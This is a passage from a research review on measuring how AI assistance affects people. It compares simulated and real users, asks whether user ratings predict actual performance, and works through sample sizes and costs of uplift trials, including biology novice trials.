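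Some explanations were badly misleading. GPT-5.2 chose to let a car run into four men rather than swerve into four women, and its explanation cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve. Depending on the model, roughly 6% to 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer.

A gain for simulated recipients is hard to interpret if they mostly ignore the explanations. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) asked language models to predict how a text classifier would label texts, for example which profession it would assign to a biography. The classifier was wrong on half of the test cases, so a recipient that always gave the correct label would score 50%. On several datasets, recipients scored above 70% knowing only the task and the possible labels, apparently because the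 same texts misled both them and the classifier. Explanations added little. One method linked "dentist" to words such as "dentistry" and "teeth", while another listed academic words that counted against that label. Recipients scored 71.2% on that group of professions with either method's explanations.

Replacing the labels with "Class 1" and "Class 2" stops recipients from relying on what they know about dentists, but it also lets an explanation score well just by revealing which profession each number stands for. When Poché and colleagues added a dummy explanation that did only this, it beat every real method, although it revealed nothing about how the classifier worked. They recommend including such a dummy in every test with hidden labels, and oversampling the classifier's mistakes, where knowing the right answer doesn't help.

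The score without help can also change. *Self-CTRL* (2026) trained a model to behave more as its own explanations described. Predictors' accuracy without an explanation then rose from 73.0% to 78.5%, which left less room for an explanation to improve it. A developer who looked only at the gain from explanations might conclude that the training had failed, even though the model had become easier to predict.

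### More confident, barely more accurate

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (January 2026), Hong and Roth gave people and models the same kind of test. The 28 volunteers, all university students, saw a yes-or-no question, GPT-4's answer and a follow-up question, and predicted GPT-4's answer to the follow-up, first without GPT-4's explanation and then with it. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, while their accuracy went from 61.4% to 63.4%.

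That is about 14 more correct predictions in 700, which could easily be chance. The volunteers' comments suggest why confidence rose so much more than accuracy. Explanations helped when they stated a rule that also answered the follow-up question. When they didn't, people sometimes abandoned a correct guess because of a plausible but irrelevant detail.

The two AI models that took the test seemed to benefit far more than people did. Explanations raised the weaker model's accuracy by about 30 points and the stronger one's by about 15. But people had to answer every question, while the models could decline, which counted as wrong. In one typical condition, the weaker model's accuracy rose from 46.3% to 76.3%. The share of questions it attempted rose from 55.0% to 87.9%, but its accuracy on those questions rose only from 84.2% to 86.8%, so most of its apparent gain in understanding came from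 attempting more questions. On follow-up questions from the same source, people scored 58% both with and without explanations.

A model's predictions matched people's on about 60% of the questions that both answered, compared with the 50% expected by chance. So Mayne and colleagues' positive results with model predictors don't show that the same explanations would help people.

### Can simulated users reproduce people's ratings?

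Among the larger studies comparing real and simulated users, *SimulatorArena* is the most favourable to simulation. In 909 conversations with nine AI assistants, 107 people either solved a mathematics problem or wrote a document, and rated each assistant from 1 to 10. GPT-4o then played the user in new conversations and rated the assistants. When playing a student, it at first wrote unrealistically long messages, averaging about 90 words compared with about 16 for real people. Dou and colleagues improved the simulation by giving GPT-4o a description of each person's habits, such as how often they asked for clarification.

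They sorted the conversations into 27 groups by assistant and by problem difficulty or document type, and compared the groups' average ratings. The rank correlation between human and simulated ratings was 0.77 for tutoring and 0.70 for writing, where 1 means identical orders and 0 means unrelated ones. When they ranked the nine assistants overall, the correlation was 0.88 for tutoring but only 0.37 for how well the assistants worked with writers. People had given seven of the nine writing assistants almost the same rating, between 8.45 and 8.82, so there were few clear differences for the simulated ratings to reproduce.

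These figures show that a model can approximate people's ratings, but not that it can reproduce what people can do. The closest the study came to measuring outcomes was checking whether the simulated student reached the correct answer when the real one did. The simulator scored 0.67 on this, where 1 is perfect and coin-tossing would score about 0.5. It also had an advantage, because Dou and colleagues based each person's profile on habits seen in the same conversation the simulator was trying to reproduce. A developer testing a new assistant could reuse old profiles, but wouldn't know how new users would behave.

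### Errors in both directions

A developer may also want to know how often an assistant will succeed, as well as whether it is better than another. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared success rates on retail tasks from τ-Bench, which tests AI agents on requests such as returning an order. The researchers ran each task five times with a simulated customer and chose 18 tasks, three at each of the six possible success rates from 0% to 100%. They then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to make the same requests.

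On the tasks where the agent had always failed with simulated customers, it succeeded with 30.8% of US participants. On those where it had succeeded 60% of the time in simulation, it succeeded with 39.0%. Across the six levels of simulated success, the average gap between simulated and human results was 15.1 points. Some of this gap comes from the study's design. If the simulation ran again, the agent would probably succeed occasionally on tasks chosen because it had failed them five times out of five. Each level also had only three tasks, so one unusual task could change its result a lot.

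That can't explain the differences between groups, because they all drew on the same tasks. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The simulated rate averaged 50% over the six levels by design, so it nearly matches the first group's overall rate, but only because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. The average gap at each level was 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 for the second. Among people aged 18 to 34, the gap between simulated customers and real participants was 18.9 points for both Indian participants and speakers of African American Vernacular English.

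The agent's success rate also depended on which model simulated the customer. With the agent unchanged, the rate ranged from 67.0% to 75.9% on the full set of 115 retail tasks. A developer who switched simulators between two versions of an agent could mistake the resulting difference for progress.

Conversations with simulated customers also failed for different reasons than those with real customers. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations of each kind and blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the simulated failures but only 24.5% of the human ones. Most human failures came from the customer's side, such as misunderstandings. Fixing the faults found in simulation could therefore miss what most often goes wrong with real customers. The study tested only one agent, so it doesn't show whether tests with simulated customers would rank several agents correctly.

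### When people decide to trust an answer

*Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?* (Wang and Hu, October 2026) tried to reproduce Rel-A.I., a study of when people rely on AI. In that study, 50 people saw the beginning of an AI's answer, such as "I'm certain it's", and chose whether to rely on the AI or look up the answer themselves. The study reported how often they relied on the AI for each combination of five subjects and three levels of certainty, 15 rates in all. Wang and Hu gave language models similar choices. The table compares the people's rates with those of Mistral Small, the model that came closest.

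| Subject and wording | People relied (%) | Mistral Small relied (%) |
|---|---|---|
| College mathematics, certain | 90 | 43 |
| College mathematics, moderate | 59 | 35 |
| College mathematics, unsure | 15 | 14 |
| Law, certain | 83 | 33 |
| Law, moderate | 50 | 24 |
| Law, unsure | 7 | 7 |

Mistral Small's rates were off by 22.5 points on average. It put the 15 rates in roughly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.84, but ranking them by certainty alone, ignoring the subject, would give 0.94. The model reproduced people's tendency to trust confident answers more than hesitant ones, which is obvious without a simulation.

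Mistral Small, the best simulation, was off by 8.3 points on average when estimating how reliance differed between subjects. Wang and Hu calculated that assuming no difference would give a smaller error, 4.6 points, and that repeating the study with 50 new people would give about 3.5. Wang and Hu conclude that their results don't justify using these models even to decide which conditions to test on people. They tested only open models with up to 72 billion parameters, so a frontier model might do better, but the study provides no evidence of this.

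### When the order survives

Kenny and colleagues explain most clearly why a simulation might get rankings right and scores wrong. They treat each simulated score as the human score plus an error. The simulation ranks two explanations correctly if their errors differ by less than the gap between their human scores. In the insurance example, people scored 60 with A and 75 with B. If the simulation adds 20 points to A and 10 to B, it gives 80 and 85, so B still ranks higher, although its lead has shrunk from 15 points to 5. If people had scored 73 and 75, the same errors would give 93 and 85, and the simulation would incorrectly rank A higher.

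Their November 2026 study ran adapted versions of five human studies of explanations on 14 models that can read both images and text. The models' rank correlations with the human results averaged 0.65, ranging from 0.31 for Gemma 3 27B to 0.88 for GPT-5 mini. The researchers compared rankings because they did not expect the models to reproduce people's absolute scores.

An average correlation of 0.65 is weaker evidence than it looks. Three of the five studies compared only three conditions, and half of the possible orderings of three conditions have a correlation of at least 0.5 with the correct one. The other two measured how willing people were to follow advice or see a film, which is closer to a rating than to an outcome. The average also leaves out the biography task, which the models could do without help.

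The best evidence concerns teaching. In the human study, people who learned to predict outcomes with one of two kinds of explanation later scored 63.6% and 61.4%, while those who learned with neither scored 59.0%. Eight of the 14 models reproduced this order on an invented task that they couldn't have memorised. Random ordering would produce about two matches. The models share much of their training data, so they aren't 14 independent tests, but the result suggests that a simulation can sometimes detect which explanation teaches better.

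Taking more samples from a model makes its ranking of conditions more stable, but it doesn't make the model more like a person, so the ranking can still be wrong about people. Kenny and colleagues found that 100 samples per condition recovered about 93% of the pairwise orderings that a model gave with all its data.

### Screening before a human trial

The evidence supports using simulated recipients to help choose what to test on people, provided the candidates differ substantially and the simulation's results have matched people's on a similar task. A developer with 20 explanations of the insurance policy could test all of them on several models and give the best four or five to human readers. Kenny and colleagues similarly recommend piloting shortlisted methods with people. The human trial would reveal if a shortlisted explanation was bad, but it couldn't identify a good one that the screening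 had excluded. Including one or two excluded explanations in the trial would show how much the screening was missing.

Simulated recipients seem most useful for finding omissions. If a model answers the flood question correctly from the policy but can't answer it from explanation A alone, A has probably left out the exclusion. A developer can check this by reading A, without assuming that the model resembles a homeowner. A correct answer from the model is much weaker evidence that a homeowner would also answer correctly, because the model may find an exclusion on page nine that most people would never reach.

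The evidence doesn't support using simulations to report how many people an assistant will help, to choose between two nearly equal versions of it, or to conclude that the assistant serves different groups equally well. *Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants* (2026) argues that researchers who make claims about people must show, rather than assume, that models match those people. It also notes that simulated answers can change with the wording of the prompt or the order of the options.

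Researchers often try to show that models match people by repeating a published human experiment with models, an approach that *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) calls "validate-then-simulate". But models that reproduce one result may not reproduce others, even from the same experiment. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), models played the board game Othello with advice from an AI assistant. Like people, they tended to get correct moves when they asked for solutions, but they didn't reproduce what happened when people thought aloud. The researchers therefore replayed real participants' messages to the assistant instead of using invented ones. This takes little extra work once the conversations exist, and it keeps real people's wording in the test, but it can't show what those people would have done with a different reply.

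## Do ratings predict how well people perform?

In the insurance example, most people preferred the explanation that taught them less. To find out how often that happens, researchers have to collect ratings and measure performance from people who received the same help. Their results depend partly on what they ask people to rate. *Liking* is how pleasant people find the help, or whether they would choose it again. *Trust* is how willing they are to rely on it. *Self-estimated benefit* is how much they think it improved their work. A homeowner could like and trust explanation A but know that they still don't understand the flood exclusion.

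### Liking

In the experiment on the fat content of meals, Buçinca and colleagues gave 65 people two kinds of explanation for a simulated AI's recommendations. One listed the ingredients the AI had recognised, and the other showed four photographs of meals it had classed as similar. Everyone answered 12 questions with each kind. Asked to choose between them, 63% preferred the ingredient lists and 68% found them more helpful. But when the AI was wrong, people answered correctly 48% of the time with the lists and 63% of the time with the photographs.

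This disagreement is narrower than it sounds, because overall accuracy works out almost equal, at about 73% with the lists and 74% with the photographs. The AI was right three-quarters of the time, and in those cases people did slightly better with the lists (81% against 78%, which could be chance). If the AI had been wrong half the time and people had behaved the same way, the photographs would have been 6 points ahead. Ratings and performance agreed on a more basic comparison. People who saw either kind of explanation rated the AI as more helpful than people who saw only its recommendations did, and they were more accurate, at 74% against 68%.

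People's actions can also show what they like. In *The RealHumanEval*, Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave 243 programmers, most of them students, 35 minutes to work through coding tasks with or without a language model. The model either suggested code as they typed or answered questions in a chat window. The researchers recorded how many suggestions people accepted and asked afterwards how helpful the model had been. Programmers without AI took 400 seconds per task on average.

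| Model | Time per task compared with no AI | Typed-code suggestions accepted | Helpfulness (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 78 seconds less | 15% | 5.1 |
| CodeLlama, larger version | 64 seconds less | 5% | 3.3 |
| CodeLlama, smaller version | 10 seconds more | 9% | 4.2 |

GPT-3.5 ranked first of the three models on both ratings and performance, but the two measures ranked the two versions of CodeLlama, a Meta model for writing code, in opposite orders. The larger version saved time and the smaller one didn't, yet programmers accepted fewer of the larger version's suggestions and found it less helpful. The difference in acceptance could be chance (p = 0.19). The evidence on time is firmer, since chat users finished tasks about 23% faster with the larger version than with the smaller one (95% interval 3% to 39%). It is therefore safer to conclude that programmers' preferences missed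 a real difference in performance than that they reliably favored the worse model.

Programmers complained that the larger version's suggestions ignored the rest of their code, and its chat replies took about 10 seconds, twice as long as the other models'. Even with these faults, it saved them time. How often people kept the suggestions they had accepted matched the time savings better than their complaints did. They were more likely to keep an accepted suggestion over the next minute if it came from the larger version. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so their ranking is of little use today.

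Guo, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM-generated plain language summaries truly understandable?*, tested 150 readers on summaries of 50 biomedical abstracts. People wrote some of the summaries, and GPT-4 wrote the others under six sets of instructions. Readers gave both kinds similar ratings for simplicity, coherence and faithfulness to the original. But they answered significantly more comprehension questions correctly after reading the human-written ones. Their written recall did not differ significantly between the two kinds.

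GPT-4 dates from 2023, so its poorer comprehension results may not apply to current models. In the more recent study by Chan and colleagues, readers understood personalised GPT-5.2 summaries that came with a chatbot better than summaries written by experts.

Individual readers' ratings partly predicted their scores. Readers who rated a summary one standard deviation higher scored about 4 to 5 percentage points higher on its questions, after Guo and colleagues adjusted for differences between readers and between abstracts. Readers who are lost may well notice and rate the summary lower. But average ratings did not show that the human-written summaries worked better. These readers also rated simplicity and coherence just after trying to answer the questions, which may have made them better judges than someone who clicks a thumbs-up without taking a test.

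People can also rate two kinds of help differently when both work equally well. Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, asked 138 groups of three to choose the best of three job candidates. Each member had some information that the others lacked. In some groups, GPT-5 summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members to contribute and argued for alternatives, either in private messages or in the group chat. All three members chose the right candidate in 56.5% of groups with each kind of help, compared with 32.6% of groups without it. Participants rated the group-chat version as more usable. With only 46 groups in each condition, the study could have missed a sizeable difference in accuracy between the two versions. If there is no difference, a developer can choose the version people like more without reducing accuracy.

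### Trust

Trust is more directly connected to performance, because people who trust a wrong answer will usually give it themselves. In the fat-content experiment, 65% of people trusted the AI that listed ingredients more, although they caught fewer of its mistakes. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations by a language model led people to follow an AI's predictions more often. Much of this increase was in cases where the predictions were wrong, and people's accuracy did not meaningfully change.

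People can also trust the right help. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 80 science and engineering students ten reasoning questions from the US law school entrance test, along with ChatGPT-5's answers. The researchers chose the questions so that six of the ten answers were right. One group of 20 students saw only the answers. The other three groups also saw ChatGPT-5's explanations, a human expert's explanations, or the probability that ChatGPT-5 gave to each option. These three groups rated this extra information from 1 to 5.

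| Shown with ChatGPT-5's answer | Accuracy | Wrong AI answers corrected | Understanding | Clarity | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5's explanation | 72.5% | 47.5% | 4.40 | 4.40 | 4.45 |
| Expert's explanation | 55.5% | 36.2% | 3.85 | 3.70 | 3.80 |
| Probabilities | 47.0% | 35.0% | 3.26 | 3.74 | 4.00 |
| Nothing else | 48.5% | 27.5% | – | – | – |

Here ratings and performance agreed. ChatGPT-5's explanations ranked first on every measure, and the students who read them were the only group to score above ChatGPT-5's own 60%. The groups' ratings differed significantly for understanding and clarity, but not for trust. Students who read ChatGPT-5's explanations followed more of its right answers and corrected more of its wrong ones, so the explanations did more than persuade. These students still failed to correct over half of ChatGPT-5's mistakes.

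Cohen and colleagues also gave 100 students visual puzzles in which they had to work out a missing panel. Students scored 24.6% alone and between 53.5% and 60.5% with four kinds of AI help. Those who saw the AI's probabilities gave the highest ratings and had the highest accuracy. But the differences in accuracy among the four kinds of help could easily be due to chance, so we can't tell from this task whether the ratings identified the best kind.

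In a third experiment, 27 students saw an AI's answer to each visual puzzle and then an explanation. The answer raised their accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8% without raising their confidence. The explanation then raised their confidence but not their accuracy. Hong and Roth found a similar effect when people predicted GPT-4's answers.

Cohen and colleagues suggest that explanations worked better for the law-school questions because those questions were also in words. Readers can check a written argument directly against a written question, but for a visual puzzle they have to translate the argument into shapes. However, the explanations for the visual puzzles came from an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the study can't separate the effect of the task from the quality of the explanations.

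### Self-estimated benefit

People can misjudge how much AI helps them even when they are experts at the work. In early 2025, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested this with 16 developers, who completed 246 real tasks on software projects they had worked on for an average of five years (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). METR chose at random whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

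Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had cut it by 20%. In fact, tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI. Outside experts also predicted that AI would save time, with economists expecting a 39% cut and machine-learning specialists 38%.

The developers were reasonably good at judging time in general. Their forecasts of how long each task would take correlated with the actual times at about 0.6, both with and without AI. They also recorded the actual times themselves, and those records contradicted their estimate. But they never saw how long the same task would have taken under the other condition.

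The slowdown was measured with old models and developers who already knew large, complicated projects well. In its next trial, METR (2026) concluded that AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026, but many developers refused to work without it, which made the size of the gain hard to measure. Even if AI now speeds people up, they could just as easily overestimate the gain.

Self-estimates also depend on what the question asks. From February to April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers and founders. The median respondent said AI had made them three times as fast. When METR asked how much more *value* they produced, the median answer was 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording. Speed and value can differ because AI makes some low-value work very quick. A researcher might build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, but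 if the dashboard hardly matters, the time saved greatly overstates the benefit.

The survey didn't measure performance, so it can't show whether these estimates were right. METR had some reasons to doubt them. Its own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial, though their work may also differ from other people's. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and they may have had unusually strong views about AI. METR knows of only one study, its own trial of 16 developers, that collected both survey answers and experimental results from the same people on the same measure.

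People may be better at judging how well they did than how much an AI contributed. In *Sensing What Surveys Miss* (2026), an assistant offered unrequested help and adapted it to the user correctly, wrongly or at random. People were most accurate and rated their own performance highest when it adapted correctly.

### Fluency, effort and expectations

Readers can mistake a text's fluency for their own understanding of it. GPT-4's health summaries scored as easier to read than the human-written ones on three standard readability formulas, but readers answered fewer questions about them correctly. People often notice they have missed something when they stumble over a sentence, and they stumble less over fluent prose. Guo and colleagues think the ratings may have mainly reflected fluency, but they didn't test this by varying only a summary's fluency. Familiarity with a topic may mislead readers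 in a similar way. Readers who called themselves experts on a summary's topic tended to spend less time on it, and they answered the fewest questions correctly.

People may also treat effort as a sign of bad help, even though help sometimes works because it takes effort. In another version of their experiment, Buçinca and colleagues asked people to predict the AI's decision, so they couldn't ignore its explanation. 61% said the ingredient lists took more thought, and 62% preferred the photographs. When people judged the meals themselves, most preferred the lists. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that these people found the lists tiring to check and so went along with the AI. If so, they preferred the lists partly because they hadn't examined them closely.

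Pupils may underrate a tutor that gives hints instead of answers. A rating given at the end of the session will reflect the effort of working out the answers but miss any benefit that appears only on a later test.

Saving effort can be a benefit even when it doesn't save time. Some developers in METR's study said that working with AI was less tiring. Someone could reasonably prefer easier work to faster work, but then their liking for the AI would be poor evidence that it made them faster.

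Ratings also depend on what people expected. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026), 162 people wrote messages, invented funny acronyms and created images with one of six models. Beforehand, some read an accurate description of their model, while others read that it was stronger or weaker than it really was. People who expected a stronger model started with a higher opinion of it, and the gap had narrowed but not closed after three tasks. The quality of their work depended on the actual model, not the description.

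People's opinions rose when the model did better than they had expected or left them feeling more capable. Opinions didn't rise significantly more among people who had produced better work, though that could partly reflect noisy grading. GPT-5 graded the work, and its grades correlated at only about 0.3 with human raters' grades, although human raters agreed with one another no better. Morabito and colleagues argue that the votes behind public leaderboards also partly measure expectations. But Arena hides the models' names from voters, which removes much of this problem. The criticism applies better to satisfaction surveys inside a product, where everyone knows which model they are using.

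### When people can see the result

Ratings should be more accurate when people know how things turned out, as they do after cooking from an AI's recipe.

Some evidence links higher ratings to better performance. *Large-Scale User Behavior Analysis in Multimodal AI-Assisted Manual Task Execution* (2026) covers about 5,000 rated conversations with an assistant for cooking and do-it-yourself jobs. On a five-point scale, ratings averaged 3.05 among people who never started a task, 3.84 among those who started one and 4.17 among those who finished. This may be partly because people who dislike an assistant are more likely to give up. In *Putting HUMANS first* (2026), people used voice assistants for tasks with steps that researchers could verify, and progress through the steps had a correlation of 0.87 with satisfaction.

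The most direct comparison used language models in place of people. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested nine AI agents that operate a web browser, for example to order food or send an email. The simulated users rated the agent when it reported back, and again after seeing what it had actually changed on the website. When a successful attempt and a failed one were picked at random, the first ratings favoured the successful one 62% of the time and the second ratings 76%, compared with 50% for a useless rating. This is what the theory predicts, but real people might rate differently.

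Li and colleagues' study also shows that when ratings and outcomes disagree, the answer key may be wrong. One simulated user asked the agent to confirm a fixed price before sending a job offer. The agent stopped without sending it, and the user rated it 5 out of 5, but the automatic check marked the task as failed because the original instructions said to send the offer. In 11.2% of the cases where an agent lost points, it had stopped at the user's request.

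People who can't see the result are much worse at judging it. Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026), in *GAUGE*, had three people read 150 conversations between customer-service agents and simulated customers. Of the conversations the readers rated as satisfying, 57.5% had failed to do what the customer needed, almost the same as the 57.3% failure rate across all 150. A good rating therefore did not predict success.

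Bodhwani and colleagues also used AI judges on a larger set of conversations, of which 40.2% had failed. A judge that saw the customer's goal and the agent's actions approved conversations that failed 20.0% of the time, and a judge that saw neither did so 32.7% of the time. The first judge was also told to focus on whether the agent solved the problem, so its better record may not come entirely from the extra information.

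The three readers had not received the help themselves, and such raters' scores can differ greatly from those of the people who did. In the study of cooking and do-it-yourself jobs, outside raters' scores had a correlation of 0.70 with one another but only 0.24 with the users' own. Recipients can also misjudge the help they get. Bodhwani and colleagues examined tutoring conversations that participants in Dou and colleagues' study had rated at least 8 out of 10, and found that 38.7% had ended with a wrong answer.

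Seeing the result isn't always enough to judge the help. The developers in METR's study saw every task they finished, and the programmers in Mozannar and colleagues' study could run their code to see whether it worked, but neither group could see how the same task would have gone with different help.

Ratings are therefore most believable when people rate whether the help worked and find out soon after receiving it. They are a weaker guide to how much the help contributed, or which of two decent assistants contributed more. They are weakest when the result comes late or is hard to check, as with a health summary or an insurance policy. Cohen and colleagues' law-school questions suggest that being able to check the reasoning can partly make up for not seeing the result. The most direct test would be to randomly assign real people to rate the same help before or after learning how it turned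 out, but none of these studies did this.

Few of these findings concern current models. Buçinca and colleagues simulated their AI, and the programming studies and the health-summary study used models from early 2025 or before. The experiments by Cohen, Córdova and Morabito and their colleagues used GPT-5, from August 2025, or older models. Li and colleagues tested 2026 models, and Bodhwani and colleagues used them as judges, but neither study collected new ratings from real recipients. Better models could make ratings more or less reliable. If nearly all of a model's answers are right, people who like and trust it will usually do well with it. But its remaining mistakes may sound as fluent and confident as its correct answers, and people who rate it without seeing the result are unlikely to notice them.

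## How many people, how much money and how long a trial needs

Researchers who test performance often end up with a difference that could be due to chance. Autor's trial, for example, had only seven junior lawyers working without AI, too few to show whether AI had helped juniors learn. How many people a trial needs depends mainly on how small a difference researchers want to detect, and they can calculate it in advance. When each person gives one answer, which is either right or wrong:

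people per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the share who succeed in the comparison condition and p₂ the share who succeed with the help. The terms in square brackets measure how much results vary from person to person. The 1.96 sets a 5% two-sided threshold, so if the help does nothing, there is a 5% chance of wrongly finding an effect, good or bad. The 0.84 gives the trial 80% *power*, which is the chance of detecting the difference if it is real.

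Suppose 60% of readers answer the flood question correctly with one explanation, and a developer hopes a new version will raise this to 64%. The terms in brackets add up to 0.47 and the squared difference is 0.0016, so the trial needs about 2,300 people per group. Detecting a rise from 6.6% to 16.6% takes about 157 people per group, because the difference is larger and results vary less when most people fail.

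Halving the difference a trial must detect roughly quadruples the number of people it needs. In the original insurance example, detecting explanation B's 20-point uplift would take about 85 readers per group, but detecting A's 5-point uplift would take about 1,530. The invented trial had 100 readers per group, which was enough to detect B's uplift but far too few to detect A's.

### Getting more from each person

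Asking each person several questions reduces the number of people needed, but by less than one might expect, because a careful reader tends to get most of them right and a hurried one most of them wrong. If *m* is the number of questions and *ρ* the correlation between one person's answers, researchers can multiply the number of people by:

[1 + (m − 1)ρ] ÷ m

If each person answers ten questions and their answers have a correlation of 0.2, the trial needs about 650 people per group instead of 2,300. Adding more questions can't reduce that below about 460. The calculation assumes that answering one question doesn't help with the next, and it covers only the questions asked. Google's trial of simplified text had thousands of readers, but its biomedical result rested on five excerpts.

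Researchers can make do with even fewer people by testing each person both with and without the help, on different questions. This removes most of the differences between careful and hurried readers from the comparison. If people's scores in the two conditions correlate at 0.7, a trial that needed two groups of 650 would need about 195 people in all. METR used a version of this design in 2025, randomising tasks instead of people, so 16 developers could supply 246 results.

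The saving disappears if the help changes how people later perform without it. A reader who has learned from explanation B how exclusions work will also do better on the next policy, which makes B look less useful. Randomising the order spreads ordinary practice evenly over both conditions, but it doesn't remove the effect of what someone has learned from the help. The design therefore suits tests of how people perform while they have the help better than tests of lasting ability.

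Partial credit helps most when few people finish, because pass-or-fail scoring gives someone who failed at the last step the same score as someone who never started. If researchers score progress, the number of people needed per group is about 16 divided by the square of the difference between the groups' average scores, measured in standard deviations. A difference of half a standard deviation therefore requires about 64 people per group. But researchers have to assume that getting further matters even for people who don't finish.

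### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The research nonprofit Active Site ran a trial in which fewer people succeeded than its designers expected. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* that 153 people with little laboratory experience spent up to eight weeks on five tasks, in 39 sessions of four hours. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The other 76 could use the internet with AI tools blocked. The main outcome was whether someone completed all three core tasks of a workflow that matters for biosecurity. Assessors judged the results without knowing which group each came from.

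Four people completed the workflow with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%). People with AI were 0.79 times as likely to succeed, but the 95% interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubled it. Two more successes would have put the AI group ahead, and Active Site points out that one or two lucky participants could change such a result.

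The result still excludes a large gain in percentage points. By a rough calculation, AI's effect on the completion rate lies between a loss of 10 points and a gain of 7. A doubling from 6.6%, which is a gain of 6.6 points, is just within that range. The researchers had planned for a gain of 21.6 points (from 18.8% without AI to 40.4% with it), and experts and experienced forecasters had predicted a gain of 15 points (from 12% to 27%). Both are well outside the range. A trial of this size would miss a rise from 6.6% to 16.6% about half the time, but if AI had caused such a rise, the AI group would rarely have finished behind, as it did here.

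People with AI seemed to get further. Hong and colleagues broke four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on every step except the last step of one task. Using a statistical model, they estimated an 81% to 96% probability that AI helped people progress, depending on the task. The steps overlap as evidence, because anyone who reaches a late step has already completed the earlier ones. After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers also devised an analysis that pooled all five tasks. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

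A modest benefit therefore seems more likely than none. How much it matters depends on whether the people who got further would have finished if they had been given more time, which an eight-week trial can't show.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), a study by Scale AI and SecureBio, found a much larger effect. Novices worked on biology problems on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts had also attempted four of the problem sets using the internet, and the novices with AI beat them on three.

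The AI models alone often did even better, which suggests one reason for the contrast. A model can supply the whole answer to a written problem for the novice to copy, but in a laboratory it can only advise, and the novice has to carry out the advice. Participants in both groups of the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. The computer study is good evidence that AI helps novices answer difficult questions, but poor evidence of how much they could then do in a laboratory.

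### What a trial costs

The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant, and took a team of four more than a year, according to a METR post by one of its researchers. The post argues that money isn't the main obstacle, because two leading biology benchmarks cost about $0.4 million and $2.9 million, and that skilled staff are harder to find. It adds that including another model is straightforward once participants have been recruited. That is true if everyone can use all the models, but a trial comparing models needs enough people using each one.

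Tests of office work can be much cheaper. *We need to get serious about uplift studies*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes giving engineers 50 software tasks that take about an hour each with AI. It estimates that this would cost around $10,000 per new model, and perhaps ten times that with experts in a valuable field. The proposal saves money by estimating how long each task would take without AI instead of paying someone to do it, so errors in those estimates would make the measured uplift wrong too.

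Ratings are cheaper still. If 70% of people prefer explanation A to explanation B, about 47 choices at $1.33 each, or $63 in all, would give an 80% chance of detecting the preference. If B teaches more than A, showing that would take about 300 readers. At ten minutes each and $20 an hour, they would cost about $1,000, or 16 times as much. A developer who collected only ratings would choose A, even though people learn less from it.

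A developer would need about 4,600 readers and $15,000 to detect a 4-point improvement. That may be reasonable before a major release, but few developers could afford it for every weekly change. Testing first with models in place of readers could reduce the number of versions that need human readers.

### Models change before the results arrive

Four new frontier models launched while the laboratory trial was running. Participants got access to GPT-5 on day 28 of 39, so the AI help being tested changed partway through. Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, six months after the last session.

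The METR post proposes running large trials about twice a year and using them to check the cheaper benchmarks that developers can run on every model. If a trial later found a danger, the developer would tighten the model's safeguards. This works for a model the developer controls, but nobody can recall one whose weights are public. The post also suggests a continuous trial, which would recruit new participants as new models appeared.

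Researchers could save money by reusing the results of people who worked without AI. Those results don't depend on outdated models, but they can still go out of date because people change. *Cyborg evals*, another LessWrong post, argues that software engineers have become so dependent on AI that they now work more slowly without it than engineers did before AI. If so, comparing today's engineers with and without AI measures both the help AI gives them now and the skill they have lost. Comparing engineers using AI today with engineers from 2022 would avoid this, but the earlier engineers may have had different abilities and tasks.

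### People who won't work without AI

METR encountered this dependence when it tried to update its 2025 trial, in which AI had slowed experienced developers down. From August 2025, it recruited 57 developers, ten of them from the original trial, who submitted more than 800 tasks from their own projects. As before, METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on each task. But it paid $50 an hour instead of $150, and more developers refused to do half their work without AI.

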